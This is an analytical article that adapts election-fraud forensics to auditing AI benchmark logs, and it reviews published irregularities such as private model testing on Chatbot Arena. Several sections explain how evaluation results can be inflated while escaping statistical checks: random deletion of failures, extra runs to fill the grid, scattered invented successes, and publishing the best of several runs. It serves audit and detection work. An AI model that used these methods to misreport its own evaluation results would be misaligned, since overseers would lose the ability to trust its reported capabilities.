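
1. Take the number of registered voters, N, from the real data.
2. Draw an honest turnout, a, and an honest share for the winner, v, from two separate normal distributions. The centres are the most common turnout and share in the real results. The widths come from stations below those values, because stuffing would have pushed stations above them.
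3. With probability f_i, apply partial stuffing ("incremental fraud"). The station gets a random intensity x between 0 and 1. The winner receives a fraction x of the votes that nobody cast, plus a fraction x^α of the opposition's votes.
4. With probability f_e, apply near-total stuffing ("extreme fraud"), which works the same way with an intensity close to 1.

After partial stuffing, the winner has

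N × [av + x(1 − a) + x^α × (1 − v)a]

votes. In the example above, adding 200 ballots corresponds to x = 0.4, since 500 people did not vote. With α = 2.3, the forger also moves about 30 of the opposition's 250 votes, and A ends up with 480 of 700 ballots, or 68.6%. With α = 0.3, the forger would move about 190. A high α therefore means mostly stuffing, and a value below 1 means mostly miscounting.

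To fit the model, a computer simulates the election for about half a million combinations of f_i, f_e and α. It keeps the combination whose distribution of the winner's share is closest to the real one, then repeats the search 100 times and averages the results.

| Election | Partial stuffing, share of units | Near-total stuffing, share of units | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia 2003 | 31% | 0.9% | 2.5 |
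| Russia 2007 | 64% | 3.8% | 2.2 |
| Russia 2011 | 64% | 3.3% | 2.3 |
| Russia 2012 | 39% | 2.1% | 1.5 |
| Uganda | 49% | 1.1% | 0.31 |

Both shares were zero or close to zero in Austria, Canada, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Poland, Romania, Spain and Switzerland. The percentages are shares of polling stations or similar units, so 64% does not mean that 64% of the votes were false.

The figure for near-total fraud is more convincing than the one for partial stuffing. In the 2011 data, roughly 3,000 Russian units recorded turnout near 100% and all their votes for United Russia, and Klimek and colleagues find it hard to think of an honest process that would do this. They are less sure about partial stuffing, because a successful campaign to bring out one side's voters also links turnout to vote share.

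They had first tried a simpler measure, the shape of the distribution of a rescaled vote share. By that measure, the results for Russia looked normal or abnormal depending on whether the units were polling stations or larger areas. The fitted shares of stuffed units changed much less. The choice of unit matters for evaluation logs too, because an auditor has to choose how to group the tasks and could try several groupings until one looks suspicious.

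### How stable the estimates are: Turkey

Turkey's 2017 referendum, which gave the president much greater powers, passed with 51.4% of the vote. Observers reported unstamped ballots and police at polling stations. Klimek, Jiménez and colleagues applied the model to the results in *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) and published a revised analysis as *Forensic analysis of Turkish elections in 2017–2018* (2018). Klimek, Aykaç and Thurner continued the work in *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* (2023).

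| Vote | Year of study | Units with signs of stuffing | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 referendum | 2017 | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| 2017 referendum | 2018 | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| 2018 presidential | 2018 | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| 2018 presidential | 2023 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 2023, first round | 2023 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 2023, second round | 2023 | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The estimate for the referendum doubled between the first version and the second, although the votes were the same. The second version used about 13,000 fewer stations and fitted the whole two-dimensional pattern of turnout and vote share. The inferred type of fraud also changed, as α fell from 1.3, which suggests stuffing, to 0.3, which suggests miscounting. The estimate for the 2018 presidential election fell from 14.8% to 8.5% when the 2023 study restricted the data to boxes with turnout and vote share both above 25%.

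The standard deviations do not cover such changes, only how much the answer varies when the computer repeats the simulation. The "four sigma" result for the referendum therefore doesn't measure how unusual the data would be in an honest Turkish election. The decline from 2018 to 2023 is more reliable because the 2023 study computed both figures the same way. Neither 2023 figure is statistically significant.

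The Turkish studies also compare small polling stations with large ones. Intimidation is easier where voters know each other and no observers come, so it should raise turnout and the winner's share mainly at small stations. To allow for regional differences, the test subtracts the district's average from each station's turnout and share and divides by the district's standard deviation. It then compares the gap between small and large stations with the gaps in 21 trustworthy elections from ten countries. The stuffing model has no such reference data. Turkey's gap was outside the normal range in 2017 and 2018 and just outside it in 2023, though far smaller than those in Russia and Venezuela.

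In the 2018 study, Klimek and colleagues argue that the irregularities may have changed the outcome of the referendum, because "Yes" passes 50% only when the smallest stations enter the running total. But "Yes" finished at 51.4%, so leaving out any large enough group that strongly favoured it would also bring it below 50%, whether or not those votes were honest. They have better evidence from observers, who in 2018 used their phones to film an attempt at ballot stuffing in Şanlıurfa, the province with the strongest signal in the small-station test in 2017.

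The 2023 study also compares each ballot box's results across the two rounds of the election, which were two weeks apart. Large swings towards President Erdoğan were much more common than large swings away from him. If the swings had been symmetric around the typical one, he would have had 342,000 fewer votes, or 0.64% of the total. He won by 4.36 percentage points. In 475 of about 192,000 boxes, the swing towards him was more than five standard deviations above average. The districts with significantly more such boxes than expected were all in the east and southeast. Because the test compares each box only with itself, lasting differences between regions cannot explain the result, but a local campaign between the rounds could.

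### Counting the excess votes in Russia

The physicist Sergey Shpilkin uses turnout to estimate the number of false votes. His method measures support for the ruling party at a "core" of polling stations that appear honest and compares it with the stations where both turnout and support are high (The Moscow Times, 2024).

If we assume that all false votes were added for one party, we can calculate what fraction of its votes are false from its official and true shares. In the September 2026 parliamentary election, United Russia officially had about 58% of the vote, or 58 votes for every 42 cast for others. If its true share was 35%, it received only about 23 real votes for every 42 cast for others, so about 35 of the 58, or 61%, are false. This is close to the estimate in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated* (Khairutdinov, 2026) that 18 million of the party's 30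 million paper votes were false. Novaya Gazeta Europe used Shpilkin's method and put the true share at 34%, according to Meduza's *Novaya Gazeta Europe* (2026).

These figures assume that the core represents the whole country. If rural areas really do have higher turnout and support the ruling party more, the method counts some of their real votes as false. For the 2021 election, Shpilkin found about 13.8 million anomalous votes, as the Free Russia Foundation (2026) reports. Meduza later made a separate check, using AI to count the people in video recordings from 3,505 polling stations. It found fewer than 2 million voters where the official results had 3.2 million votes, according to The Moscow Times (2025), and extrapolated to as many as 17.1 million stuffed ballots nationwide. The national figure is rough because the recordings came from only 19 regions, but the gap at the recorded stations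 doesn't depend on any theory about turnout.

The method fails when too few honest stations remain or when turnout is unclear. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) first calculated 31.6 million false votes in the 2024 presidential election, then 22 million after excluding Moscow, where many people voted online. The newspaper added that the fraud was so widespread that nobody could establish the share of real votes with any certainty.

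### Mebane's mixture model

Mebane's model, eforensics, also treats the stations as a mixture of three groups: no fraud, incremental fraud and extreme fraud. Klimek's model gives one percentage for the whole election, while Mebane's estimates each station's group and its number of fraudulent votes. It separates "manufactured" votes, which should have been abstentions, from "stolen" ones, which should have gone to the opposition. It can also allow normal turnout and vote share to differ by region.

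Even with these refinements, the model gives the odd result that Ohio in 2004 was slightly worse than Uganda's 2011 presidential election on two measures. It places 1,924 of Ohio's 11,364 precincts (17%) in the incremental group and counts 6.4% of the leader's votes as fraudulent, compared with 3,921 of Uganda's 23,827 polling stations (16%) and 5.7% of the leader's votes. The two elections differ clearly only in the extreme group, which contains 447 stations in Uganda and five precincts in Ohio. Mebane discusses Ohio as a case where strategic behaviour complicates the estimates, and he maps the flagged precincts against the locations of 41 megachurches, which may have mobilised their members.

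To validate the model, he compares its estimates with decisions by courts and election authorities. In France in 2017, Mexico in 2006 and Uganda in 2006, places with more estimated fraud were more likely to have their results annulled or complaints upheld. But the French and Mexican comparisons divide the estimated fraud by the winner's margin. That ratio is high in any close race, and courts have more reason to annul close races, so some of the agreement would appear even if the fraud estimates were noise. The Ugandan comparison doesn't divide by the margin, and it shows that the model does detect something real, though the link to upheld complaints is loose. An additional 100 estimated fraudulent votes at a station raise the odds of an upheld complaint by about half.

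### The dispute over honest correlation

All these methods can flag ordinary politics as fraud. A party may have an effective local organisation in the region where it is popular, which raises turnout where its vote share is high. Strategic voting can have the same effect, since it is most useful in close races, which also attract voters. Mebane, Klaver and Miller (2016), in *Frauds, strategies and complaints in Germany*, acknowledge that many tests are poor at distinguishing such behaviour from fraud.

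Klimek's group has two replies. The first is that differences in support alone do not cause the model to detect fraud. In Canada, the winning Conservatives had 16.5% of the vote in Quebec but over 40% in most other provinces. Turnout was similar across provinces, and the estimated fraud was zero. The second is to compare each station with others in its district, as in the Turkish tests. This removes differences between districts but, as the group accepts, not those within a district.

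A more direct check is to run the model on results known to be free of fraud. According to Walker and Huseman (2026), in *His model was built to detect voter fraud*, the political scientists Michael Alvarez, Justin Grimmer and Marc Meredith simulated such results, and eforensics still found about as much fraud as it had in Pennsylvania's 2024 presidential election. Mebane called this "no surprise", since a simulation without fraud can still contain the effects of high mobilisation, and he prefers to test the model on real elections. But his answer concedes that the model cannot separate fraud from high mobilisation, and he also says this in a written response to his critics.

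In *Fraud Detection Without Specificity*, Kim (2026) ran the same kind of check on two decades of South Korean elections. Kim generated fraud-free data with the same distributions of turnout and vote share as the real results, and the model flagged between 5% and 31% of the units. Across 58 pairs, the estimates for real and synthetic data had a correlation of 0.98. Part of that correlation is expected, because real fraud would also affect the distributions that the synthetic data copy, so it doesn't prove that the Korean elections were clean. The false alarms on fraud-free data are stronger evidence against the model. The largest estimates for real data were for presidential elections from 2002 to 2012, in which nobody had alleged fraud, and not for the disputed election of 2020.

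The disputes have had consequences outside universities. Mebane's working paper on Pennsylvania estimated more potentially fraudulent votes than Donald Trump's margin of victory, and an activist group cited it in a lawsuit demanding a hand count. Several pages into the paper, Mebane wrote that "maybe most or almost all" of the manufactured votes in the incremental group were false positives. Walker and Huseman report that registered Republicans turned out at higher rates than registered Democrats in nearly every county, which would produce the same pattern without fraud. They also found errors in how he interpreted the data, and he then revised his estimate of the number of precincts with extreme fraud. According to Votebeat's *A warning from Korea* (2026), South Korean politicians used his analysis of their country's 2020 election to allege fraud, but a Supreme Court investigation found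 no misconduct.

*Statistical and Mathematical Evidence of Rigged Parliamentary Elections in Georgia, 2024* (2024) also concludes from an anomaly that an election was rigged. It compares official results with simulations and estimates that about 175,000 votes were manipulated. Kirill Kalinin, a former student of Mebane's who works on the same methods, told Walker and Huseman that the methods work well on autocracies but that he was "not so sure about democracies". A plausible reason is that fraud in autocracies can be too large for mobilisation to explain. An AI laboratory that wants to gain three percentage points would be closer to the democratic case.

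### Completed share and pass rate

For an evaluation log, the auditor can plot the share of each task group's planned runs that were completed against the group's pass rate. Calculating that share requires a record of the planned runs.

Suppose that each of five task groups has 100 planned runs, of which 60 would succeed in an honest and complete evaluation.

| Group | What happened | Runs counted | Successes | Completed share | Pass rate |
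|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing unusual | 100 | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| B | Someone dropped 20 failures | 80 | 60 | 80% | 75% |
| C | 20 runs on hard tasks timed out, and the evaluator excluded them | 80 | 60 | 80% | 75% |
| D | 10 runs crashed, regardless of outcome | 90 | 54 | 90% | 60% |
| E | 10 runs crashed, and someone filled the gaps with invented successes | 100 | 64 | 100% | 64% |

B's dropped failures put it on the opposite side of the plot from a stuffed ballot box. Injected successes raise both the completed share and the success rate, as the step from D to E shows, but only if the group is missing runs. In a group with all its planned runs, a forger would have to replace failures, and the completed share would stay at 100%.

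Groups B and C have identical totals, so no test on those totals can distinguish a laboratory that deletes failures from one that excludes timeouts under a rule it announced in advance. The individual records can help, because Inspect logs which limit a run hit. If the auditor counts group C's timed-out runs as failures, the pass rate returns to 60%. The auditor can't restore group B's missing runs this way, because they were deleted. A forger could relabel ordinary failures as timeouts instead of deleting them, so the auditor should also check whether those runs lasted as long as the limit.

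Differences in difficulty cause more trouble because they can look like injected successes. In an easy group of 100 runs, two might time out and 90 succeed, so 98% complete and 92% of those pass. In a hard group of the same size, 40 might time out and 15 succeed, so 60% complete and 25% of those pass. The easy group is higher on both measures even though nobody injected any runs. Election data has the same problem when voters in one region both turn out more and prefer the winner.

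The remedy is also similar. The auditor should compare each group with its own normal pass rate, taken from reference data that count timeouts as failures. The easy group is about 2 points above its normal rate of 90%, and the hard group is 10 points above its normal 15%. The hard group, with its lower completed share, now has the larger excess, which correctly indicates that failures are missing from the score. The published scoring rule determines whether leaving them out is acceptable.

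Most benchmarks have far too few task groups for a mixture model. Klimek and colleagues found that their estimate of near-total stuffing became unreliable with fewer than 100 units. With ten task groups, even a simple correlation between completed share and excess pass rate must exceed 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Before using such a test, an auditor should run it on simulated logs that have realistic crashes and timeouts but no tampering, and count how often it raises a false alarm. Critics of eforensics did the same with elections.

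### How much the score should vary between repeats

Repeats offer a cleaner comparison, because the tasks stay the same. If task i has success probability p_i and the runs are independent, the variance of the score from one pass through n tasks is

[p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2) + … + p_n(1 − p_n)] / n²

If p is the average success probability, this variance is at most p(1 − p)/n, its value when every task is equally hard. Unequal difficulty reduces it. For example, a task that the model always or never solves contributes no variance.

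For example, a model might always solve 240 of 500 tasks, never solve 140, and have an even chance on the remaining 120. Its average score is 300 out of 500, or 60%. If all 500 tasks were equally hard, the number of successes would have a variance of 500 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 120, which gives a standard deviation of 11 tasks or 2.2 percentage points. The true variance is 120 × 0.25 = 30, which gives a standard deviation of 5.5 tasks or 1.1 points.

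An outsider who sees only the totals of several repeats can use the upper limit of 120 as the variance. The test sums the squared differences between each total and the average, then divides by this variance. With five repeats, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, which exceeds 9.5 in 5% of cases. The true variance cannot exceed the limit, and unequal difficulty lowers it, which makes false alarms rarer.

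Suppose five unaltered repeats give 294, 298, 301, 307 and 300 successes, and someone then changes failures to successes in the last one. The table shows the p-values for excess spread, calculated first from the totals alone and then with the true variance of 30. An auditor could learn that variance from reference data on each task.

| Failures changed | Last total | p-value, totals only | p-value, task rates known |
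|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 94% | 56% |
| 20 | 320 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 40 | 340 | 2.1% | 3 × 10^-9 |

Totals alone reveal only crude tampering. A gain of four percentage points in one repeat goes unnoticed, and a gain of eight points is only just suspicious. If someone adds the same number of successes to every repeat, the spread does not increase. Too much spread can also occur without tampering, because an outage or a change of model version affects many runs at once, so the runs are no longer independent.

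Totals that are too similar are harder to judge, because 120 is only an upper limit on the variance and the true variance may be much smaller. Suppose the five repeats give 299, 300, 300, 300 and 301 successes. If the variance were 120, totals this close would have a probability of about 1 in 29,000. But if the model always solves 298 tasks, never solves 198 and solves each of the other four half the time, the variance is 1 and these totals are normal.

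An auditor with the full log can check this using the repeats. For a task with k successes in five repeats, k(5 − k)/20 is an unbiased estimate of p_i(1 − p_i). A task with two successes contributes 0.3, and one with five contributes nothing. The sum over all 500 tasks estimates the variance that the totals should have. If the sum is about 1, a consistent model would produce totals this similar, but so would copied repeats, so the auditor would also need to compare the transcripts. If the sum is about 30, the model's results on individual tasks change a lot from one repeat to the next, yet the changes almost cancel out each time. The probability of that is about 1 in 1,800 if the runs are independent. Somebody may have adjusted each repeat to reach a target score, or the tasks may have shared a fixed token budget, so that using more on one left less for the others.

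The upper limit also applies when comparing two scores from different sources. If a laboratory and an outside evaluator each run the same 500 tasks once under the same settings, and both score around 60%, the standard deviation of the difference is at most 3.1 percentage points. A gap of more than 6.1 points is therefore significant at the 5% level, and checking this doesn't require access to either log. With the task-level rates in this example, a gap of 3.0 points would be significant.

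## Dropped runs: what a log cannot show by itself

Comparing repeats can reveal tampering with one of them, because the other repeats show what is normal. This doesn't work if someone deletes failed runs at random throughout the log. We can prove that no test on the remaining outcomes alone can distinguish such a log from the complete log of a better model.

### Why random deletion leaves no trace

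Suppose that a model's runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p. Somebody then goes through the log and deletes each failure with probability d, tossing a new coin for each one. Every run ends in one of three ways:

- It succeeds and stays in the log, with probability p.
- It fails and stays in the log, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d).
- It fails and disappears, with probability (1 − p)d.

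A run stays in the log with probability p + (1 − p)(1 − d), so the pass rate among the remaining runs is

p′ = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

The remaining runs are also independent, because each run's fate depends only on its own outcome and its own coin. To check this, take m remaining runs and any sequence of outcomes with k successes. Given that these runs stayed, the probability of the sequence is

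p^k × [(1 − p)(1 − d)]^(m − k) / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)]^m = p′^k × (1 − p′)^(m − k)

The right-hand side is the probability that an honest model with pass rate p′ would produce the same sequence in m runs, which completes the proof.

For example, if a model makes 1,000 runs with a pass rate of 60% and somebody deletes 30% of the failures, about 600 successes and 280 failures remain. The log now has about 880 runs and a pass rate of 68.2%. Any test will flag it exactly as often as it flags an honest log of the same length from a model with a true pass rate of 68.2%. If the test raises a false alarm on 5% of such honest logs, its power is also 5%. Using a longer log or combining tests doesn't help.

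Medical researchers openly make the same kind of selection in case-control studies, where they might include every patient with a rare disease but only a fraction of the healthy people. *Local central limit theorems, the high-order correlations of rejective sampling* gives the formula for this design, with the fraction of healthy people included in place of 1 − d. The researchers know that fraction because they chose it, but an auditor doesn't know d.

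The proof assumes that deletion depends only on the outcome. If someone deletes every failure among the last 300 runs, about 180 successes in a row remain, which an order test would easily catch. The deletions don't have to be independent of each other, though. If a forger deletes randomly chosen failures until the pass rate reaches 68%, the remaining outcomes are no longer strictly independent, but every order of them is still equally likely, so order tests still can't detect the deletions.

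### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The result also holds when some tasks are harder than others. Deleting 30% of the failures multiplies the odds of success (the number of successes per failure) on every task by 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43. A 15% pass rate rises to 20.1%, and a 95% pass rate rises to 96.4%.

The Rasch model, a standard way to describe test results, sets the odds of success equal to the test-taker's ability divided by the question's difficulty. Multiplying all the odds by 1.43 is therefore the same as raising the ability by 43% and leaving the difficulties unchanged, so the log is consistent with a better AI model attempting the same tasks. Statisticians know this problem from logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds. *Deep non-parametric logistic model with case-control data and external summary information* (2024) explains that data selected by outcome still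 give the right differences between groups, but cannot give the overall level.

That paper also points to a remedy, which is outside data on how common each group should be. For a log, this means knowing how many runs each task should have. Suppose there are 100 easy tasks with a 95% pass rate and 100 hard ones with a 15% pass rate, each with the same number of repeats. After deletion, the log contains the following:

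| Tasks | Successes | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 950 | 35 | 985 |
| Hard | 150 | 595 | 745 |

The two totals should be equal. If each remaining failure stands for c original failures, then 950 + 35c = 150 + 595c, which gives c = 1.43. The auditor can conclude, without knowing the planned total, that 30% of the failures are missing and that the true pass rate is 55% instead of the reported 63.6%. This assumes that deletion explains the whole difference, but crashes that are more common on hard tasks would also make the totals unequal.

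A forger can defeat this check by making extra runs. If the forger still deletes 30% of the failures but repeats each task until ten runs survive, the grid of tasks and repeats is full. Each hard task needs about 13.4 attempts on average, and the surviving outcomes have exactly the distribution that an honest log of a better model would have.

### Invented successes scattered through the log

The block of 60 invented successes in the earlier example was easy to find because its rows were consecutive. A more careful forger could scatter the invented successes, filling each new row with one with probability f and otherwise copying the next genuine outcome. Each row is then a success with probability f + (1 − f)p, independently of the others. If tasks are equally hard, the result again matches an honest log from a better model.

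To raise the pass rate from 60% to 68.2% by adding successes, a forger needs f, the injected share of the log, to be about 20%. With 1,000 genuine runs, the forger would have to add about 257 successes, but could reach the same rate by deleting about 120 failures. Deletion is also safer for the forger because it requires no invented transcripts.

Results from other models can help detect scattered successes when tasks differ in difficulty. If a model never solves certain tasks, deleting failures leaves its pass rate on them at zero, but inserting successes raises it to about 20%. An auditor might find ten successes spread thinly over 50 runs on tasks that no other model has solved. If a new model were the first to solve them, it would probably solve some repeatedly and fail the rest.

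Comparing a model's results with those of other models can also reveal that someone deleted its failures in only one subject, because the model will look unusually strong there. The comparison doesn't help if someone deleted failures evenly across all tasks, because that looks like a general improvement.

### Information that restores detection

The number of planned runs is the most useful addition to the log. If 1,000 runs were planned and the log has 880, with 600 successes, the true pass rate is between 60% (if all the missing runs failed) and 72% (if they all succeeded). *Causal bounds for outcome-dependent sampling in observational studies* (2020) similarly uses the size of the original group to calculate what share of it ended up in the data.

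Some evaluators already divide by the planned number of runs. In *StopLoss* (2026), a study of when AI agents should give up on a task, one model had verdicts for 261 of 266 coding tasks and solved 132. Dividing by 266 gives 49.6%, while dividing by 261 would have given 50.6%.

Counting every missing run as a failure can be too harsh. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, planned 300 trials of a statistical method and set 23 aside because of technical faults. The method succeeded in 269 of the remaining 277, or 97%. Counting the 23 as failures lowered the success rate to 90%. But 20 of the 23 had left full records, and the method had succeeded in 19 of those. Including these 20 results raises the rate to 96%, even with the other three trials counted as failures.

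Serial numbers can also reveal a missing run, provided the laboratory cannot reassign them. The unique identifiers in an Inspect log are not enough, because they aren't sequential, so a deleted one leaves no gap. Cryptographic protection can show that nobody altered a record after writing it, but as Theodoro points out, a record that nobody wrote leaves no gap in the chain of records. A counter also has to record every run. When 5% of an agent's actions bypassed the counter in his simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true number of actions only 0.2% of the time.

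Times and token totals give a rougher check. If 120 deleted runs took ten minutes each, they leave 20 hours of unexplained computing time, or two hours if ten ran at once. A laboratory can edit both totals in its own log, so a bill from an outside provider is better evidence. A company that tests its own model on its own servers may not have such a bill.

A second log from an outsider is better still, even if it is incomplete. Suppose an outside server recorded 90% of the 1,000 runs, whatever their outcome, and the laboratory deleted 120 failures. On average, the logs would compare as follows:

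| Where the run appears | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both logs | 792 |
| Laboratory's log only | 88 |
| Outside server's log only | 108 |

The 108 runs that appear only on the server are direct evidence of dropped runs. To estimate how many runs are missing from both logs, we apply capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. We multiply the numbers of runs that appear in only one log and divide by the number that appear in both: 88 × 108 / 792 = 12. Adding these 12 to the 988 logged runs gives the expected total of 1,000.

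The estimate depends on the two logs losing records independently. Theodoro tested a version of the method by replaying recorded agent sessions while interrupting the software that forwarded the logs. With two such logs and a separate record of what the agents had changed, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 trials. With only the two logs, which lost records in the same outages, it did so in ten. The method also failed in simulations where the logs lost more of the actions that the separate record could not show. When the loss rate for those actions was a fifth higher, the success rate fell to 19%, with no warning in the output. An auditor would have the same problem if the outside server tended to lose long, unsuccessful runs.

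### Retrying until the model succeeds

The table compares deleting single failures with two other ways to drop runs, for a model with a true pass rate of 60% on 1,000 equally hard tasks.

| Practice | Runs made | Runs in the log | Reported pass rate | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting 30% of the failures | 1,000 | about 880 | 68.2% | Single runs, which leave holes in the grid |
| Trying each task up to three times | about 1,560 | 1,000 | 93.6% | Earlier attempts, but every task has a run |
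| Publishing the best of ten evaluations | 10,000 | 1,000 | about 62.4% | Nine complete logs |

With up to three attempts, a task fails only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the pass rate is 93.6%. The laboratory discards about 560 of its 624 failures, which has the same effect as deleting 90% of them in the formula above. But a new attempt replaces each deleted one, so an auditor who checks only that each task has one run will find nothing wrong.

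Retrying raises a score less when tasks differ in difficulty, because a model fails every attempt at a task it cannot solve. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) evaluated coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt and 52.9% when a success in any of five attempts counted. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, five attempts would have given 87.9%. Another agent rose from 63.5% to 76.2%, while equal difficulty would have given 99.4%. These gains are still far larger than most differences between competing models.

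Retrying also distorts how success rates vary across tasks. With three tries, the success rate on a hard task rises from 15% to 38.6%, and on an easy one from 95% to 99.99%. According to the Rasch model, a model that solves hard tasks 38.6% of the time without retries should still fail about 15 of 1,000 runs on the easy ones, while the log with retries would contain almost no such failures. An auditor who knows from other models which tasks are easy could notice this. It would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove that runs were dropped, since real models follow the Rasch model only approximately.

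Evaluators can retry openly. UK AISI documents a built-in option in Inspect, "max", that scores each task by its best repeat. The log keeps all the repeats, so an auditor can recompute the score as an average. Evaluators can also have good reasons to replace a run. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), each configuration made 882 runs, three on each of 294 tasks, and the evaluators reran those in which the test setup, not the agent, had determined the outcome. They published the number of reruns for each configuration. Such a rule is fair if the evaluator applies it to successes as well as failures.

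### Publishing the best of several evaluations

Publishing the best of several complete evaluations can raise a score by a few points without changing any log. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the best of several attempts has a higher expected score than a single attempt whenever the scores vary.

The size of the gain depends on the standard error, which is the typical chance variation in one evaluation's score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected gain is the standard error multiplied by the average maximum of a set of standard normal numbers, one for each evaluation. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains this for the related case of the highest bidder in an auction. For ten evaluations, the multiplier is 1.54. With a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found for coding agents, the published score will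 be 2.3 points too high on average.

| Evaluations | Multiplier | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |

Real results are close to this. Bjarnason and colleagues tested one model ten times. Its scores averaged 23.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the best was 26.4%.

Suppose a laboratory runs an evaluation ten times and publishes one of the logs. That log is complete and unaltered, so it passes every bookkeeping check. Because the laboratory chose it only for its total, the order of its outcomes is as random as in any honest log with that total. The missing runs are all in the other nine logs, so the auditor needs evidence that those evaluations took place, such as a bill for ten times as many tokens or a planned-run record that specified in advance which evaluation would count.

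An auditor who knew the model's true pass rate would still miss most cases. A test at the 5% level flags the published score only if at least one of the ten evaluations scored high enough to trigger it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If the auditor instead has the score from one independent repetition of the evaluation, with its own standard error of 1.5 points, the chance of flagging the published score falls to about 25%.

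More repeats within each evaluation reduce the gain from reporting only the best evaluation. With five independent repeats, the standard error falls from 1.5 points to 0.67, and the best of ten evaluations is only about one point too high. The laboratory would also have to run the whole task set 50 times.

Selection is harder to judge when the candidates are different versions of a model, because the winner may really be better. *Decision System Engineering* uses the term "reliability" for the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality. If reliability is one half, about half of the winner's lead over the average version is luck. A laboratory can avoid the problem by choosing a version using one set of runs and reporting its score on a new set.

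### Voter rolls and missing ballots

The deletion formula applies to elections too. If 1,000 people vote, 60% of them for candidate A, and somebody removes 30% of the other ballots, A's share rises to 68.2%. The remaining ballots look as they would if A were more popular. But voters normally sign the register at the polling station, so officials can compare 1,000 signatures with 880 ballots and see that 120 are missing.

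The voter roll also limits how many ballots anyone can add, but often only loosely. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, call the number of registered voters a weak upper bound and recommend signatures and records of ballots issued as tighter ones. At Vlasikha, where 65% of the 17,189 registered voters did not vote, the roll alone would have allowed about 11,000 extra votes. Bañuelos and Stark treat a list with more ballots than people cast as initial evidence of ballot stuffing or another serious problem.

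Election auditors also have a method for missing ballots. They draw ballots at random from a list and look for the paper originals. If they can't find one, they count it in the way that most damages the reported winner. Bañuelos and Stark prove that this rule is strict enough even if nobody knows how many ballots are missing, as long as there is an upper limit on the number cast. *MERGE* (2024) applies the rule to paper ballots that are delayed or lost in the mail.

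An auditor of an evaluation could do the same with a planned-run record. The auditor draws 100 runs at random from a list of 1,000 planned runs and asks for the original record of each. If the records of 120 failed runs have disappeared, about 12 of the 100 will be missing. Counting those as failures gives an estimate close to the true 60%, with a standard error of about five points. Bañuelos and Stark doubt that any method would work without an upper limit on the number of ballots, and a log without a planned-run record has no such limit on the number of runs.

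The list of planned runs must also cover every evaluation the laboratory carries out. Otherwise, the laboratory could carry out ten evaluations in private and publish only the most favourable. Election officials don't face this problem, because a vote takes place publicly on an announced date.

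## What has been found in published AI evaluation results

The best-documented irregularities in published AI results are selective reporting and wrongly scored runs. Investigators found the selective reporting by watching a public leaderboard from outside, and the wrong scores by reading transcripts. They did not use order, digit or spread tests, so we can't infer from their findings how many laboratories' logs would pass or fail such tests.

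### What laboratories and leaderboards publish

Kirgis and colleagues note that evaluators of AI agents typically report only an overall pass rate. Some leaderboards publish more. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, gives a confidence interval with each score, and the organisers of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, have begun to release logs.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how often reported results lack settings needed to repeat the evaluation. Their database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. They checked each combination of model, benchmark and metric for a few of these settings.

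| Gap in the public record | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one of these settings is missing | 96.5% of combinations |
| No limit on the length of the model's output | 95.6% of combinations |
| No temperature | 93.9% of combinations |
| No evaluation plan or limits | 100% of combinations for AI agents |
| Only one party has reported a score | 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs |

For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings and developers disclosed none. The database's field for a preregistration link, the closest thing to a record of planned runs, is empty for every benchmark. Some of this information may be in the original reports but missing from the database, because the database relies on automatic converters, copied leaderboards and volunteers.

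Scores published by different organisations for the same model and metric differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). This is weak evidence of tampering, because the organisations may have used different settings and Reuel and colleagues did not account for chance. If the threshold means five percentage points, two honest evaluations on a 198-question benchmark could differ by that much up to 31% of the time when the true pass rate is 60%.

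### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Each of these battles compares two runs. The leaderboard's software estimates a strength for every model, where a model of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a / (a + b). It converts the strengths to points on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a battle.

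Researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions investigated this leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Cohere sells language models, so the researchers who work there are criticising competitors. The team found that a few companies tested many unreleased versions of a model at once, under code names, and could then publish only the version they preferred.

The leaderboard's published data leave out battles with unreleased models, so they could not have revealed this. The researchers therefore gathered their own sample from January to March 2025. Their script took part in 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the models who they were and who had trained them. It then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The leaderboard discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the sampling should not have affected the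 rankings.

Before Meta released its Llama 4 models, models with 27 different code names gave responses that identified them as Meta's. A smaller sample from the leaderboard for image tasks contained 16 more. Google had ten private models on the main leaderboard, Amazon had seven, and academic laboratories had none. The researchers could not attribute another 14 anonymous models.

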